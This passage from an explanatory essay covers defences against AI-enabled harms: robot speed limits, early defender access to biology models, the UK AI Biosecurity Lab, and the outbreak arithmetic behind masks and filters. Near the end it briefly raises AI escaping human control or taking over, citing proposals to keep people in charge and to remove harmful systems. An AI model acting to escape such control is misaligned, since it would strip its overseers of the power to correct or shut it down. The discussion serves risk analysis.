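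Limits built into a robot protect people from bad instructions, whoever wrote them. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk towards the other team's table. A sensor that stops the motors near an obstacle would have prevented this whether or not Claude was involved. Speed limits also make impacts less energetic, because a robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A 15-kilogram robot carries 7.5 joules at one metre per second and 67.5 joules at three.

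Built-in limits, such as a cap on a robot arm's speed, are much better at preventing accidents than at stopping someone who means harm. The arm makes the same movements whether it is mixing a medicine or a poison, so a speed limit affects both equally. An owner may also be able to remove the limit.

### Giving defenders the capability first

AI companies can give their best models to defenders before everyone else has the same ability. OpenAI began doing this in biology in May 2026 with Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected groups free use of GPT-Rosalind. Universities, charities, government-linked teams and small or medium-sized companies can apply from anywhere in the world, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Rejected applicants can revise their proposal and reapply, but they get no detailed feedback.

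The programme's results are mostly still to come. At launch it provided access to a model, but the treatments and warning systems were still goals. Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, was examining how the model could help its scientists interpret data and choose promising treatments. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add it to a system for designing proteins. OpenAI also gave access to CEPI, an international coalition that wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

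Even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, other defences would need to slow the spread until then. If infections double every five days, they grow about a million-fold in 100 days (2²⁰). If masks and cleaner air lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, infections grow 32-fold (2⁵).

Britain announced a larger effort in October. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The government committed £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

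The headline total of up to £300 million therefore includes both money and products. Credits can't pay for a freezer or a clinical trial, and their value depends on the companies' prices. They could still be very useful if the lab has enough biologists and equipment to act on the models' suggestions.

| Measure | In place | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Biodefense | Free access for the first groups | Tools and treatments that protect the public |
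| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Funding commitments and a mission | Details of its scientific advisory committee, and its first results |
| UK vaccine production | Moderna's factory at Harwell | Vaccines for threats nobody has seen yet |
| UK network of biosecurity centres | A pledge of £1 billion | The new centre, due in 2033–34 |

The vaccine factory opened in the year to July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. It is less novel than an AI lab, but a country that can design a vaccine in a day still needs somewhere to make it.

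Software defenders are getting similar help. The same British package promises £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will search for flaws in important systems. Finding more flaws will help only if the systems' owners can repair them, which was the difficulty with Linux.

### Technology that favours defence

Supporters of defence-favouring technology want society to develop protective tools faster than dangerous ones. This avoids having to decide who is trustworthy. An air filter removes germs equally well whether an attacker released them or a colleague sneezed them out, and it works without monitoring either person. It also prevents ordinary infections, which offsets part of its cost even if no attack comes.

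Such a defence can fail often and still end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If filters and masks prevent 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 100 cases:

| Infections prevented | People each case infects | New cases after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| 60% | 1.2 | About 620 |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 35 |

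The first row would be lower in practice as people became immune or changed their behaviour. But an outbreak still shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new infection on average, so a modest improvement in defence can keep a cluster from becoming an epidemic.

Critics have good replies besides Barnett and Scher's doubts about biological weapons. Filters cost money, and a building owner who pays for them gets only part of the benefit, because they also protect everyone the occupants would have infected. Research into treatments can produce dangerous knowledge. Companies that sell powerful AI also benefit from the idea that more AI is the answer to its risks.

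The last criticism applies more to model credits than to masks. Toner's list of defences includes stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and disease monitoring, most of which governments could buy today. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. These defences would help against natural pandemics too, so the strongest case for them doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

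### Harms that adaptation can't absorb

Remedies work only when enough survives to repair. Insurance can replace stolen money and a backup can restore a hospital's records, but compensation can't bring back the dead. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage becomes permanent if it continues unchecked even for a short time. Their example is AI disrupting the labour market so badly that the resulting instability is harder to fix than the job losses would have been.

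A catastrophe can also destroy the means of adapting to it. A vaccine campaign needs electricity, transport and healthy nurses. If an epidemic and an attack on the power grid happened at the same time, each would weaken the response to the other. Similarly, citizens who have lost their bargaining power to the owners of AI can't easily make a government share the gains or change the rules.

AI that escapes human control may be the hardest case. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping people in charge of important decisions and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. That could work if control is lost gradually and people can still switch the systems off. Toner excludes an AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

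Even very good defences may not be enough against a catastrophe nobody can recover from, because a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. A country can tolerate an occasional stolen database, but keeping the total risk of such a catastrophe from 100 independent attempts to about 1% would mean stopping 9,999 attempts in 10,000. No screening system or air filter is likely to be that reliable, so developers would have to find a capability this dangerous before release and withhold it.
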